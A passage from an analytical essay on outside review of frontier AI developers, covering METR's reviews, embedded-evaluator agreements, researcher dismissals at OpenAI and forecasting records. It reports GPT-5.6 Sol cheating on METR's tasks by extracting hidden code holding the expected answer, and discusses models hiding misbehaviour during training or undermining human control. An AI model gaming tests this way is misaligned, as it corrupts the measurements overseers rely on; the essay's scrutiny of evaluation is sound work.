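The review of automated research led to smaller changes. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to specify that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements in the model's tools. It also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, since progress could speed up dangerously if AI systems ran every experiment and people just chose the direction of research.

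If METR had considered only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied instead on its own tests and the model's record in public use. That approach is sound for a model already in use, but a reviewer can't take it with one that nobody outside the company has tried. The survey's forecasts covered three months, and METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model. The forecast period was nearly over by then, so METR was partly judging a prediction by its outcome.

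Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't, and its checks changed only the wording of one minor point. A veto can still distort the public record. If four out of ten reviews are unfavourable and a developer blocks two of those four, the unfavourable share of published reviews falls from 40% to 25% (two of eight). Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR announce that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact reviews but not block them.

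No one is required to commission an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the company's August 2026 risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust had not.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

A reviewer with good access may still be unable to measure what a model can do. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR treats the attempts in which it cheated.

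| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

There are reasonable arguments for the first two methods. Someone who cheats on a task hasn't shown whether they can do it. Leaving out those attempts avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

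For forecasting, the choice matters a great deal. Suppose again that a threshold is the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, and that the time horizon doubles every four months. At 11.3 hours, the developer has

$$4\log_2\frac{40}{11.3} \approx 7.3 \text{ months}$$

before a model reaches the threshold. At 71 hours, a model would have reached it more than three months ago. The same tests on the same model therefore give dates almost 11 months apart, before anyone with a stake has touched the numbers. A developer that wanted a later date could choose the first method and defend it as standard practice.

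METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on scores from the company under review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol was also below the lower threshold, High. METR's conclusion about Critical neither confirms nor contradicts that.

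METR made a forecast of its own in August 2025. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models operating beyond human control. Three months later, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and considered the model a low-risk improvement. The forecast held for that model, but "unlikely", like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", is too vague to score.

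OpenAI had a legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR thought that a test just before release could never show whether a model had learned to hide misbehaviour during training, and that a reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

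### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to provide this kind of access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access comparable to that of its staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. OpenAI's Sam Altman made his pledge on 12 September, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access".

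More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what they thought the promise should mean in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to use several independent evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and protect them from retaliation. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on what they find. They should also be able to go directly to the board, which would make directors less dependent on executives for information.

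GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, examines seven choices that determine what an embedded assessment can achieve: its scope, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when they start, the terms of their contract, what they can disclose, and who they can take a serious concern to. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

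#### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
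- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

These terms go well beyond what METR had when it tested Sol. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research has the right to describe the limits of its work publicly, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for something to be removed because it is unfavourable.

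The terms still give reviewers less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

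OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He is right about the published terms, though this first phase could still lead to agreements that come closer to the commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

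The pilots are also short compared with how fast models improve. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the best model at the end of Apollo's stay may handle tasks twice as long as the best one at the start. More importantly for forecasts, OpenAI has asked the four to study how models behave and how well the company monitors them, but not to estimate when a model will reach a capability threshold. METR has proposed a review closer to that, which would assess how much AI systems are speeding up a developer's own research.

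### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns a lot by talking with staff, who know which results surprised them and which tests they distrust. A dispute over such conversations became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publish details.

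The researchers believe the company used this as a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

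The published evidence doesn't settle which account is true. A company that lets outsiders see unreleased models has to enforce confidentiality, and it may be unable to describe a breach without revealing more. But if Korbak's description of the meeting is accurate, other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, so they have a reason to say less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI included METR in the November pilots.

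### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Researchers have not yet tested how payment affects AI evaluators, but they have tested it with pollution auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator.

Suppose an auditor charges a factory £20,000 a year and expects to keep the client for five more years. If reporting a violation has a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor £50,000 in fees on average. The auditor therefore has a financial stake in the factory's results, even without owning any of it.

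Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

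Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much like the euro-area deficit forecasts that stopped at 3%. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this to roughly 6%. Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

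Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI, if developers agreed or a law required it. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose which qualified evaluator examines which company. The main obstacle is the small number of evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of their experts have worked for AI companies or know people who do.

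Repeat measurements are harder to use in AI evaluations. An engineer can go back to a chimney and take another sample, but two honest evaluators could test Sol and report 11 hours and 71 hours unless they first agreed on how to treat cheating. Checking a forecast takes even longer, because the check has to wait for the outcome, which may be months away. A central body could partly address this by recording each evaluator's forecasts and considering their accuracy when it assigns later work.

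Most developers can still choose whether to have an outside review, though Illinois will require audits from 2028. Requiring an audit is not enough by itself. Gujarat's factory audits were compulsory too, but auditors became more truthful only when factories stopped choosing and paying them and somebody checked their work. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory based on its audit, while METR's reviews of Anthropic gave no regulator that power.

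### Forecasters with little at stake

Even a reviewer with no stake in the outcome may forecast badly, as the Office for Budget Responsibility did on productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, has found a similar problem in forecasts about AI.

In 2022 it ran a tournament for experts on global risks and for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

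| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 2035 | 2030 |
| Chance that it would happen by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast had a squared error of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Across all four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These four errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated errors would be, because they all came from the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in AI.

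Another of the institute's panels made a mistake that bears more directly on capability thresholds. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and most expected it to happen after 2030. Later testing showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team. The specialists misjudged the date even though they considered the ability important, estimating that it would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

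In the earlier formula, $o + bs$, panels like these have a small $s$ but a large $o$. Their bias is also towards late dates for dangerous abilities, the same direction as a developer's incentive. Suppose a model will cross a threshold in 12 months. The developer privately expects this but reports 18 months, and an independent panel sincerely forecasts 36. A reviewer who averages the two forecasts gets 27 months, which is further from the truth than the developer's 18.

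A reviewer could correct for the panel's record of late forecasts by moving its dates earlier, as transport planners add an uplift to cost estimates. But that record covers only a few questions from one period of rapid progress, and the same correction would make the dates too early if progress slowed. Better information might help more. The virology panel made its forecasts about two months before a model with the ability became public, when OpenAI's own staff may already have had relevant results. An evaluator embedded at the developer could see such results and make a forecast, with a date and a probability, before the developer announced its own.
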